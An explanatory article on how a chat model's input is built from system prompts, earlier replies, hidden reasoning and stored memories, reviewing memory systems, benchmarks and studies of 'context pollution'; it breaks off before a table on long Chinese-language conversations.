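# How Recent Replies and Long-Term Memory Shape a Language Model's Next Reply

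## What does a language model read before it writes a reply?

A large language model is a statistical model of text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents so that it can compute which words are likely to come next in any passage. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude wrap a program around such a model. The program gives the model text that includes the user's message, then shows the user the continuation as a reply. The model's next reply is based on text that includes this earlier reply, the user's new message, the instructions of whoever runs the assistant, and sometimes notes saved from earlier conversations.

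Because of that loop, a mistake or a habit of style in one reply can affect later replies. Most experiments that measure this effect change one part of the model's input, hold the rest fixed and compare the outputs, so it helps to know exactly what the input contains.

### One token at a time

Models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply or the reply reaches a length limit.

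Call all the text the model receives the context, $C$. If a reply $a$ consists of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its probability is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(a \mid C) = p(x_1 \mid C)\; p(x_2 \mid C, x_1) \cdots p(x_n \mid C, x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

From the second token onwards, the model conditions on its own output. The loop has no step for removing a token, so if the model starts a sentence badly, the bad start stays in the text and the model can only write a correction after it.

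Prefilling, a feature that lets developers write the start of a model's reply, makes the process easy to see. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the developer asks for the Latin for "ant", offers three options, and starts the model's answer with "The answer is (". Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to a single token, adds "C". The model continues from the developer's words as it would have from its own.

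A setting called temperature controls how randomly the program picks each token. At zero it always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks unlikely ones more often. Some newer models no longer give developers this control. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the setting has no effect on DeepSeek's models when they reason before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove it from requests whenever reasoning is on. Researchers therefore cannot set the temperature to zero to make their results easier to repeat when these models are reasoning.

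The model relates each token to the earlier ones by an operation called attention. In its standard form, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process the token at position $i$, it compares that token's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token up to that point and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

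Here $d$ is the length of the query and the key. The model then multiplies each value by its weight and passes on the sum. It does this many times in parallel in each layer, so one token can draw on an earlier word for grammar and on a different one for the subject. Models also encode each token's position, so position can affect the result. The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so the user's words and the model's own earlier replies go through the same operation. If the model treats them differently, it learned to do so in training.

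### How a chat becomes one text

A language model relies on role markers to tell who wrote each part of a conversation. A developer sends the conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the system, the user or the assistant, and software joins the list into one long sequence. DeepSeek's format for its V4 models is typical. A short conversation begins with a marker for the start of the text, followed by the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions ("You are a helpful assistant."). The user's question follows, with a marker before it that opens the user's turn and a marker after it that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues the sequence from there.

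With stored memories included, the assistant's reply at turn $t$ is a draw from

$$a_t \sim p(a \mid S, M, u_1, a_1, \dots, u_t)$$

where $S$ is the system prompt, $M$ the stored memories that the program has put in, $u_1$ to $u_t$ the user's messages, and $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$ the assistant's earlier replies, also called the assistant history. The same formula, with the system prompt folded into the context and no separate term for stored memories, appears in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), a paper from the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft Research.

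Tool definitions, the results those tools return, images, and documents can also take up room in the context. On recent Claude models, a developer can add a system message partway through the conversation, and Anthropic gives it the same authority as the original instructions.

The terms $a_1$ to $a_{t-1}$ stand for whatever text appears under the assistant's label, which the model may not have written. Anthropic tells developers that they may fill earlier assistant turns with "synthetic assistant messages", and researchers make heavy use of this option. For instance, in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" and had the same model answer again. The model has no private record of its original replies. If it did, the edit would leave that record intact and the experiment would be hard to interpret.

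### What lasts from one call to the next

Between calls, the model keeps only its weights, the numbers set by training. Anthropic describes its interface for developers as stateless, and so does DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation*, which tells the caller to join all the previous history and send it with every request. OpenAI calls each text generation request "independent and stateless". Anthropic explains that its programming assistant, Claude Code, resends the system prompt, the project context and every prior message and tool result each time the user sends a message.

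Some services store the transcript and resend it to the model for the developer. A developer using OpenAI's interface can pass the identifier of the previous response and leave the transcript on OpenAI's servers. Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a conversation for up to five minutes after its last request. Both store the transcript in a database outside the model. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in the chain as input.

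Caching can also look like memory. The keys and values that attention computes for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the provider can save them and reuse them if the beginning of the input has not changed since the last request. OpenAI requires the whole saved stretch to match before it reuses anything. Caching saves time and money. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that the first token of the reply arrives 7% faster for inputs of 1,024 tokens and 67% faster for inputs above 150,000 tokens. Caching does not change the reply, according to Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*.

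This makes "memory" an ambiguous word for chat assistants. Suppose an assistant suggests a lentil curry to a user who does not eat meat. The model learned in training that lentils are a common substitute for meat. That knowledge is in its weights, so it is available in every conversation, and nothing the user types will change it. The information that this user avoids meat may come from a message sent an hour ago in the same conversation. The model can use that message because the program has sent it again with every request since, but the message would be gone in a new conversation. Alternatively, the user may have mentioned it last month, and the program saved a note in a file and pasted it into the context today. Only this last case is stored memory, and it lasts until the note is deleted. The model receives the pasted note as text in its input, just as it receives the hour-old message.

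An early message also has to fit in the context window, the most text a model can hold at once. The window is a million tokens on current Claude models and 200,000 on some older ones, and the reply being written counts towards it. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to a "working memory", as opposed to the data the model was trained on. If the input alone is too long, Anthropic's interface returns an error, so a chat application has to shorten the conversation first. It may drop the oldest messages or use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. After compaction, anything the summary left out no longer affects the reply.

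### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before the visible reply, and the user usually sees little or none of it. The model conditions on this reasoning as it writes the reply, as it does on everything else it has generated. Whether the reasoning stays in the context for the next turn depends on the system, and the defaults have been changing.

For a long time, the usual practice was to discard a model's reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which the visible input and output carry over from step to step but the reasoning does not. GPT-5.6 models reverse that default and reuse the available reasoning from all turns unless the developer chooses otherwise, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*. Anthropic's interface similarly strips earlier reasoning on older Opus and Sonnet models and on Haiku models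 up to 4.5, but keeps it by default for Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and later versions of each. For Kimi K3, Moonshot AI tells developers to return each assistant message complete with its reasoning. DeepSeek's V4 models still drop reasoning from earlier turns unless the model called a tool. In that case, the developer has to send the reasoning back in all later turns.

Many systems drop a model's past reasoning before its next reply, but several of the newest keep it. This difference matters when interpreting experiments. If the reasoning is dropped, an error can carry forward only through the visible replies, but if it is kept, a wrong assumption can reach the next turn without ever having appeared in a reply. Editing only the visible reply would then leave the assumption in place. Developers cannot always edit the reasoning either. Anthropic, for example, attaches a cryptographic signature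 to it, and its interface rejects altered reasoning.

### How much of the input did the model write?

In an ordinary chat, most of it. Take a conversation in which the user's questions run to 40 tokens and the replies to 400, with a system prompt of 500 tokens and 150 tokens of stored memories. After ten exchanges the user asks an eleventh question. Leaving aside role markers and hidden reasoning, the model's input now looks like this:

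| Part of the input | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 500 | 9.8% |
| Stored memories | 150 | 2.9% |
| Eleven user messages | 440 | 8.6% |
| Ten assistant replies | 4,000 | 78.6% |
| Total | 5,090 | |

The model wrote 79% of the input for its eleventh reply. Its share is zero for the first reply, 35% for the second and slightly more than half for the third. The share then rises more slowly towards a limit of 91%, because the model writes 400 of every 440 new tokens. If the system also kept 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning from each turn, the input for the eleventh reply would hold 15,090 tokens, 93% of them written by the model.

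These figures depend on the kind of conversation. If the user pastes in a 20,000-token report, the model's share in the first version of the example falls to 16%.

The length of a passage also doesn't determine how much it influences the reply. The instruction "answer in French" takes up a handful of tokens in a system prompt and changes nearly every word of every reply, while a 400-token answer to an earlier, unrelated question may change nothing. Li and colleagues separated the effects of length and content in 264 conversations by replacing each of the assistant's earlier replies with either a single "Acknowledged" or that word repeated to fill the original length. Final scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one, so the content of the old replies had made the difference and their length hardly mattered.

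Some replies affect the final result much more than others. Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse when it received a task in pieces than when it received the whole task at once. They blanked out one earlier reply at a time and had the model redo everything after it. The final score did not change at 57.6% of the positions they tested. This is limited evidence that those replies were harmless, because the score is a coarse measure. On tasks marked right or wrong, all the selected conversations had ended in a wrong answer, so an unchanged score means only that the new answer was also wrong, though it could have been a different wrong answer.

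## How do long-term memories get into the model's input?

A memory system is software that runs around the model, saves information from one conversation and puts some of it into the context of a later one. Most published systems follow the same steps. A language model reads the conversation and extracts facts worth keeping. The software compares them with the facts it has already stored, then adds, changes or deletes entries. When a new message arrives, the software retrieves some entries and pastes them into the context. *MemFactory* (2026), a framework for building such systems, has separate modules for extracting, updating and retrieving memories. A fact can be lost at any of these steps, which leaves the assistant without something the user has already told it.

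### Extracting and updating facts

Mem0, a widely used open-source system, is a good example of the first two steps. In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) describe a program that waits for an exchange between user and assistant to finish. The program then gives a language model the exchange, the ten messages before it and a running summary of the whole conversation, and the model returns a list of facts. For each fact, the program looks up the ten stored memories closest in meaning. The model then chooses to add the fact as a new memory, merge it into an existing one, delete a memory that it contradicts, or do nothing.

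To find memories close in meaning, the program converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the program compares two lists by the cosine of the angle between them.

Suppose the store contains "User is vegetarian" and the user mentions ordering salmon. The model might delete the old memory or change it to "User eats fish but not meat". If the salmon was for somebody else, either change removes a correct fact from the store.

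Zep, a commercial system, avoids that loss by keeping old facts. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes a store that holds the original messages alongside a graph of facts, each linking two things, such as a person and a city. The store records when each fact started and stopped being true, as well as when the system recorded it and marked it as expired. If a model judges that a new fact contradicts an old one, the program sets the old fact's end date to the new fact's start date. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) points out that these dates let the system answer where a user lived in February even after the user has moved.

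Systems also differ in when they resolve contradictions. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) contrasts CUPMem, which revises its stored state as it writes, with APEX-MEM, which only appends and resolves changes when a question comes in. Waiting to resolve them keeps the evidence intact, but the system must then resolve the conflict correctly again for every answer.

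A memory system can keep old facts and still handle updates badly. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) tested Graphiti, the engine inside Zep, on 385 deliberately difficult cases. Graphiti did best on cases about when a fact was true, passing 24% of them. It passed 13% of cases in which the update was a paraphrase, and one of 40 that combined several facts. Stores that kept the raw text scored 82–100% on most categories. Part of this gap arises because the test checks for specific wording, and Graphiti's search returns facts that a model has rewritten. Still, anyone who needs the user's exact words would have the same problem.

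### Choosing which memories to insert

Many later systems follow a retrieval rule from a simulation of small-town life. Park and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, ran 25 characters on GPT-3.5 Turbo and saved everything each character observed as a list of short sentences. The lists outgrew the context window, so before each decision the program scored every memory and inserted the highest-ranked ones that fitted:

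$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of hours of game time since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program saves the memory. For example, cleaning up the room got a 2 and asking a crush out got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory's embedding and the embedding of the current situation. Before adding the three scores, the program rescales each one so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

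A memory that hasn't been retrieved recently can still outrank one that has, if its importance and relevance are high enough. For example, using values that are already scaled, a memory last retrieved two days ago has a recency of $0.995^{48} \approx 0.79$. With an importance of 0.3 and a relevance of 0.4, it scores 1.49. A memory last retrieved thirty days ago has a recency of only $0.995^{720} \approx 0.03$, but with an importance of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.8, it scores 1.73. Recency halves about every six days, so after a month it adds almost nothing to the score, down from a maximum of one point. Importance and relevance can still add up to two points together.

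The rescaling makes real scores depend on which other memories are in the list. If these two memories were the only ones in it, every component would become 0 or 1, and the totals would be 1 and 2.

The program measures recency from a memory's last retrieval, so retrieving the thirty-day-old memory makes it count as recent again. An hour later, that memory would score about 2.7 for an equally relevant question. The rule therefore has its own feedback loop, because retrieving a memory once makes the program more likely to retrieve it again.

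*GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city traffic, reuses the rule that scores each memory by adding its recency, its importance and its match with the current situation. The rule has no term for whether a memory is still true. *Time and Space* (2026) objects that a timestamp belongs to the memory and does not show how long the fact was true. "User lives in Leeds" and "User has moved to Bristol" are both relevant to a question about local restaurants, and the Leeds memory could score higher if the program had retrieved it that morning.

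Zep stores dates to handle facts that change, but *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) argues that Zep ignores time when it retrieves them. Rasmussen and colleagues describe Zep as searching by meaning, keyword and links in its graph, then inserting each fact into the model's input with its dates. The model has to infer from those dates which fact is current.

### A profile, a search or a summary

An assistant can skip retrieval and insert the same short profile of the user into every conversation. This avoids the risk of a search missing a fact, but the profile has to stay short, and all of it is in the context even when the user asks about something unrelated. Searching past chats can recover an exact detail from years of conversation, but the search may miss it. Compaction is instead for a current conversation that has grown too long for the context window.

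*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) combined all three. Its program divides the context into fixed instructions, a small block of key facts about the user and the assistant's persona, and a queue of recent messages. The model edits the block and searches older messages by writing commands that the program runs.

Compaction begins when the input fills, say, 70% of the window. The program inserts a message to warn the model that space is running out, so that the model can save important details first. At 100%, the program removes messages amounting to about half the window. The model writes a new summary from the previous summary and the removed messages, and the program puts it at the front of the queue. On the original GPT-4, which had an 8,192-token window, the warning would come at about 5,700 tokens and the program would later remove about 4,100. The removed messages stay in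 a database that the model can search.

Each compaction after the first summarises an earlier summary. If each compaction has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail has about a 59% chance of surviving five compactions.

Packer and colleagues compared summaries with search by asking about details from five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly from a summary of those sessions and 92.5% when it could search the full record through MemGPT. The test favoured search because it asked for narrow details that a summary tends to leave out. How well search works also depends on the model running it, and with GPT-3.5 Turbo, MemGPT reached only 66.9%. *CALMem* (2026) uses both methods, running compaction when it has to and searching for the details that compaction removed.

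A memory can reach the model in forms other than text. *MemOS* (2025) proposes a system that manages three forms of memory: plain text, saved results of the model's computation (chiefly the keys and values used in attention), and knowledge in the weights. The system can train stable, frequently used text into a small set of additional weights. The memory would then influence replies without appearing in the context, so an experimenter could not remove it by editing the context.

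### ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

ChatGPT has two main memory settings. The first uses saved memories, which OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* describes as details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The second, "reference chat history", lets ChatGPT also use information from past chats, though it does not remember every detail. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* also lists a memory summary, files in the user's library and connected apps as places where remembered information may be stored.

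A background process that OpenAI calls "dreaming" picks out useful information from the chat history, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Users can read and correct the memory summary. It may omit details that ChatGPT can still use in its replies, according to AI Toolbox's *How to manage ChatGPT memory 2026*, a third-party guide checked against OpenAI's help pages on September 27, 2026.

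OpenAI's original announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, said that temporary chats would not use memory. They still create no memories, but AI Toolbox reports that they can now use existing ones unless the user chooses "Unpersonalized" before the first message.

The evidence for Claude and Gemini is less direct. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites system prompts that people had extracted from the assistants, which suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of memories, as text, at the start of each conversation. It also gives Claude as an example of an assistant that extracts memories at the end of a session, and ChatGPT as one that extracts them after each turn. Its sources date from 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI has since upgraded ChatGPT's memory, so the details may be out of date. If the big assistants still work broadly this way,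 they rely more on a profile that is always in the input than most of the research systems do.

### How well do they recall and update facts?

LoCoMo, a common test of conversational memory, consists of ten long conversations between two people. Each has about 26,000 tokens over several sessions, and about 200 questions. In April 2025, Chhikara and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer the questions with different kinds of memory, and a language model judge the answers:

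| What the model received | Tokens | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 26,031 | 72.9% |
| Memories from Mem0, graph version | 3,616 | 68.4% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 1,764 | 66.9% |
| Memories from Zep | 3,911 | 66.0% |
| Two passages of the original text, found by search | 512 | 61.0% |
| All memories that ChatGPT had generated | 4,437 | 52.9% |

Giving the model the whole conversation scored higher than using any of the memory systems, but the memory systems were faster. The slowest 5% of replies took at least 17.1 seconds with the whole conversation, compared with at least 1.4 seconds with Mem0. ChatGPT's memories did worst on questions about time, scoring 21.7%, mainly because most of the memories had no dates, even though the prompt had asked for them.

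Mem0's own developers produced these figures, and Zep's developers also tested their own system. In January 2025, Rasmussen and colleagues reported that Zep improved accuracy by up to 18.5% over their baselines on LongMemEval, which tests memory across sessions, including memory of facts that change.

The 2026 results are mixed. *MemReader* (2026) reports clear gains on both tests, particularly in updating facts and reasoning about time. It also found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained specifically for extraction could match GPT-4o-mini at that step. According to Windows Report, OpenAI says ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

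*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower results in its analysis of errors on LongMemEval, LoCoMo and two other tests. Depending on the test, 47–66% of questions were answered wrongly when the retrieved text lacked the necessary evidence. A further 6–14% were answered wrongly even though the evidence was there. Adding the two lowest figures gives at least 53% wrong answers on every test. LoCoMo scores evidently depend a great deal on the model, the memory system and the judge, so comparing them across papers is risky.

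Xiang and colleagues conclude that these tests mostly measure retrieval. But the evidence they count as missing must also include facts that the system never saved, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* attributes many errors in graph-based memory to extraction. A developer therefore cannot tell from a low score alone which step to fix.

LoCoMo has also become too short to show that an assistant needs a memory system. A 200,000-token window holds seven of its ten conversations, and all ten together fill only about 25% of a one-million-token window. The test originally included questions with no answer in the conversation, but Chhikara and colleagues left those out because the reference answers were missing, so their scores don't measure how often a system invents a memory. These tests don't measure whether the model should have used a memory at all, which matters because memories can make a model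 agree with a user's mistakes.

### Notes written by a model

In most of these systems, a language model writes the memories. Later conversations include them as background information, without an assistant label to show that a model wrote them. A note such as "User prefers short answers" might record the user's request or the model's guess, and the wording alone may not be enough to tell which.

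*Generative Agents* deliberately stores the model's guesses as memories. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, the program shows the model the latest 100 memories and asks what questions they raise. It then retrieves memories for each question, asks the model for insights and saves those as memories. Later insights can build on earlier ones, so a wrong conclusion about a character can become evidence for another wrong conclusion.

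Extraction can also turn an accurate conversation into a misleading note. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) gave Mem0, MemOS and Zep simulated chats of up to eight messages in which a user expressed a misconception. For chats about moral dilemmas, Mem0 returned an average of 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens. In their error analysis, extraction tended to keep the user's misconception and lose the context that corrected it.

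Such an error is hard to catch when a model merges notes without seeing the conversation. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants remember their work with a user, includes a prompt for updating notes about the assistant's own identity, methods and knowledge. The model receives the existing notes and those from the current session, but not the dialogue. It can detect that two notes disagree, but it cannot check either against the conversation.

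Zep makes that check possible by linking each fact to the message it came from. In ChatGPT, a user can accidentally remove the original message while keeping the memory. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory created from it, so the model can still use its own wording in future conversations after the exchange that could have corrected it is gone.

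## Does a model need its own earlier replies to answer well?

Users often refer back to a model's earlier replies, for example by asking it to shorten a draft, which it cannot do if the draft is missing from its input. But the earlier replies also contain wrong guesses and other mistakes. Several research teams have removed or replaced these replies to test whether the model's next answers get worse, and on many turns they don't.

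### Tasks revealed in pieces

Much of this work builds on *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and Neville. They split complete tasks, such as maths problems and coding exercises, into pieces called shards. In a sharded conversation, a program playing the user reveals one shard per turn, reworded to fit the conversation so far. The model replies every turn, and its replies stay in the context. The researchers compare its score with its score when the whole task arrives in a single message.

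All 15 models that Laban and colleagues tested did worse on the sharded version. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the average drop as 39%. Laban and colleagues blamed the drop mainly on models guessing at information the user had not yet given and attempting a final answer too early.

A maths problem in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* by Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) shows how a model's early guess can lead to a wrong answer. The user first says that John has an 80-foot tree. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, assumes that the tree is a cylinder 10 inches across and calculates its volume. Over the next four turns, the user explains that John can use 80% of the tree, that he cuts this part into 4-foot logs, that each log makes five planks and that each plank sells for $1.20. The model uses its volume in every step and arrives at $97.80. The correct answer is $96,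 which the same model reached when its earlier replies were left out of the context.

Huang and colleagues attribute the error to the invented diameter, but the diameter cancels out. However thick the tree is, 80% of 80 feet makes 16 four-foot logs. The model also miscalculated the volume, writing 44.2 cubic feet where its own dimensions give 43.6. With some rounding, that turned 16 logs into 16.3. Guessing the diameter led to the error by adding an unnecessary calculation, and each later reply reused the wrong result.

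Newer models still score lower on sharded tasks. Li and colleagues tested five models on 627 tasks, which covered function calls (commands to other software), code, database queries, maths, descriptions of data tables and summaries of documents. On a scale from 0 to 1, sharding lowered the average score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The average loss was 0.186, or about a quarter of the score when the whole task came in one message. Grok 4.5 scored highest on whole tasks but lost more than Luna, so a high score on whole tasks doesn't guarantee the smallest loss.

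Sharding gives the model a task in pieces, and the model's premature replies accumulate between them. Huang and colleagues separated these two effects on 103 sharded maths problems by replacing the earlier replies with a short placeholder, which recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

In one of these problems, GPT-5.2 had to work out how much tea there was at the start of a party, given that 10 quarts were left. When the user said that four students drank 1.5 quarts each, it gave a complete answer of 4 gallons. The user then said that 16 students drank 2 quarts each. GPT-5.2 dropped the first four students and answered 10.5 gallons instead of the correct 12. Without its earlier reply in the context, it counted both groups. The second message could be read as a correction of the first, and the finished answer in the context probably made that reading more natural.

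### Results from real chats

The sharded test favours removing the model's earlier replies, because the user's messages contain the whole task by design. Real users also write messages such as "the second one is not working", which can't be understood without the reply they refer to.

Huang and colleagues therefore took 350 real conversations, 200 from the ChatGPT logs in a collection called WildChat and 150 from a similar collection, ShareLM. Each had five to ten exchanges. From the second exchange onwards, they had four models answer the user's message with the full history and with four reduced versions of it. The models were Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. Another model, GPT-5, then compared each pair of answers for quality and for staying on topic. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well as they had with the full history:

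| What the model received with the new message | Quality | On topic |
|---|---|---|
| The user's messages and one-sentence summaries of the replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The last exchange only | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| The user's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Nothing else | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a generous standard. Huang and colleagues counted a reduced history as comparable if the 95% confidence intervals of the two win rates overlapped or came within 10 percentage points of each other, so a model could do measurably worse with the reduced history and still meet the standard. Even so, it is surprising that the summaries and the last exchange came so close with roughly an eighth of the context.

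The models often answered better with summaries than with the full history. With their full replies in the context, they tended to repeat what they had already said. In one conversation about how neural networks are trained, the user asked three questions in a row about the same formula. With the full history, the third answer was a list of eight points, only two of which dealt with the third question. With summaries, the answer was a third as long and addressed what the user had asked. Across the four models, summaries shortened the median answer by about 25%.

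The reduced histories worked partly because many messages needed no history. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the users' later messages as new, self-contained requests, such as "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film". Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on something earlier ("Use Python instead of Java for the code example"), which a model can often act on by starting again from the user's original request. The remaining 33.1% referred to something earlier without saying what to change, as in "Reflect on your response". The full history helped most on both kinds of follow-up and made little difference on new requests. These shares come from conversations of five to ten exchanges that contained certain keywords, so they may not hold for chats in general.

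The judge, GPT-5, looks fairly reliable. One of the researchers scored 80 of the comparisons by hand and agreed with it on quality in 74. A bigger problem is that the version with only the user's messages included an instruction to focus on the most recent message, and the full version didn't. The comparison therefore doesn't completely isolate the effect of the replies.

Despite the paper's title, the replies in the main comparison came from the logs, not from the models being tested. Those in WildChat were by GPT-4 models. Huang and colleagues ran a second version in which each model saw its own replies. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers with the replies than with only the user's messages. The other two models had benefited from the logged replies but did at least as well without their own, probably because GPT-4 wrote better replies than these two smaller models did. The second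 version left out the summaries, so their advantage over the full history has not been tested with a model's own replies.

### Context pollution

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors, fabrications or stylistic habits that carry over from a model's earlier replies into later ones. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for it in 150 WildChat conversations, using replies generated by GPT-5.2. Haiku flagged 104 of 729 turns (14.3%), in 59 of the conversations.

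In 39 of the flagged turns, GPT-5.2 continued with the task or assumptions of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. It reused faulty code in 30 turns and repeated a false fact in 27. The few others mostly involved long-winded reasoning habits. The researchers checked only some of the flags by hand, so 14.3% is an estimate that depends on how accurately Haiku flagged the turns.

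Their lead example involves UMAP and t-SNE, two methods for drawing complex data as points on a flat chart. A user asked GPT-5.2 for a function that made a UMAP chart, and it wrote one that compared data points using Jaccard distance, a formula suited to yes-or-no data. Later the user wrote "Use TSNE instead". GPT-5.2 rewrote the function for t-SNE and kept the Jaccard setting. When its earlier replies were missing, it wrote t-SNE code without that setting.

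Huang and colleagues count this as a bug because, they say, Jaccard distance is incompatible with the standard t-SNE method in scikit-learn, a popular programming library. That is doubtful, since programmers can choose the distance measure for t-SNE in the library, and the user's data were still yes-or-no. The example clearly shows GPT-5.2 copying from its earlier reply, but the copied setting may have been a reasonable choice.

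Another case is more convincing. GPT-5.2 wrote code for an Android chart using a library called Vico and invented some of the addresses the program was supposed to load its parts from. The user said the code was wrong and pasted in the correct way to call the library. GPT-5.2 replied "You're right" and changed the function names to match, but kept the invented addresses. When its earlier reply was left out of the context, it gave the correct addresses.

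### Does the filler test prove the cause?

Long contexts can make a model less accurate regardless of their content, so Huang and colleagues tested whether length alone could explain the flagged turns. They took the 96 turns in the three most common categories and replaced every earlier reply with random text of the same length, taken from Wikipedia or, for the coding cases, from unrelated programs. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and Haiku checked the new answers and flagged none of them.

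This proves less than it seems, because the test could hardly have come out any other way. Haiku's task was to find problems that came from an earlier reply. Once random passages about other subjects had replaced the earlier replies, GPT-5.2 had almost nothing to carry over. Even if GPT-5.2 had invented the same false address for the Vico library again, Haiku would have had no reason to flag it, because no earlier reply contained it.

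Another problem is that Huang and colleagues regenerated only the 96 flagged turns. GPT-5.2's answers vary from run to run, and Haiku's average confidence in the original flags was only about 0.75, so some of the 96 would probably have lost their flags if GPT-5.2 had answered again with the original history. The test also cannot show whether the filler would have caused new errors in the other 633 turns. A fairer test would regenerate all 729 turns with both histories and look for particular errors, such as a false address, wherever they came from.

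In one of the new answers, GPT-5.2 apologised for its "earlier replies", calling them "unrelated garbage text". It treated the planted passages as its own, presumably because they were labelled as the assistant's.

Li and colleagues have better evidence that content matters. They scored the final answer, so an error counted whether or not an earlier reply contained it. Their two neutral histories, one short and one padded to the original length, raised scores by almost the same amount.

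### Help and harm in the same test

The padded histories covered only 264 conversations. In their main test, Li and colleagues took 2,973 finished sharded conversations, replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the same model write the last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Sharding had lowered the average score by 0.186, so replacing the replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

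This small gain is an average of large effects in opposite directions. Scores on function calls rose by 0.223, while scores on code fell by 0.133. Four of the models improved, but DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.149. In a coding task, an earlier reply may contain a draft program that the model can extend, whereas an early function call may be mostly a guess because the model doesn't have all the details yet. That would explain the difference between the tasks, though Li and colleagues did not test it. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek V3.2 depended on its replies so much more than the other models.

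In 1,924 conversations involving function calls, code, database queries or maths, where answers are marked right or wrong, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures.

Some of these answers would have changed without any edit. Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but the models still did not always give the same answer. When the team reran 60 edits of single replies twice each, only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all three times. The team had chosen the edits with the largest effects on the first run, and those effects were more likely than most to be partly due to chance, so the models may be more consistent in general. A direct check would have the models generate the last replies again with the history unchanged and count how many answers flipped.

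Even without that check, the counts put a limit on the noise. With an unchanged history, the original answer and the new one are two draws from the same distribution:

$$P(\text{wrong, then right}) = P(\text{right, then wrong})$$

Rerunning alone should therefore rescue about as many answers as it spoils. It cannot easily explain 108 more rescues than spoiled answers, so the net gain, from 69.1% right to 74.7%, looks real. But rerunning could account for as many as all 195 spoiled answers and 195 of the rescues. Those equal counts would be 32.8% of the failures but 14.7% of the successes, because there were fewer failures to begin with. The 50.9% rescue rate therefore probably overstates how many conversations failed because of the old replies.

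The fall in code scores is stronger evidence that earlier replies can help. Random changes should roughly cancel out across a whole type of task, but the 95% confidence interval for code is entirely below zero, from −0.180 to −0.087.

These results are also limited because Li and colleagues kept the user's messages unchanged, although the program playing the user had chosen them in response to the original replies. If an assistant had said only "Acknowledged", a real user might have explained more.

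### Replies that restate the user's constraints

In the longer conversations that Ye and colleagues studied, good earlier replies could help a model remember what the user had said. Their benchmark, by researchers at Tencent and Peking University, has 209 tasks in Chinese, each a conversation of 12 to 76 turns. For three of its six types of task, they compared a model's answers after its own replies, after replies by GPT-5.5, and after the user's messages alone. They ran this once on 17 configurations of models, some of which were the same model with reasoning on and off. DeepSeek-V4 Pro marked the answers out of 100:

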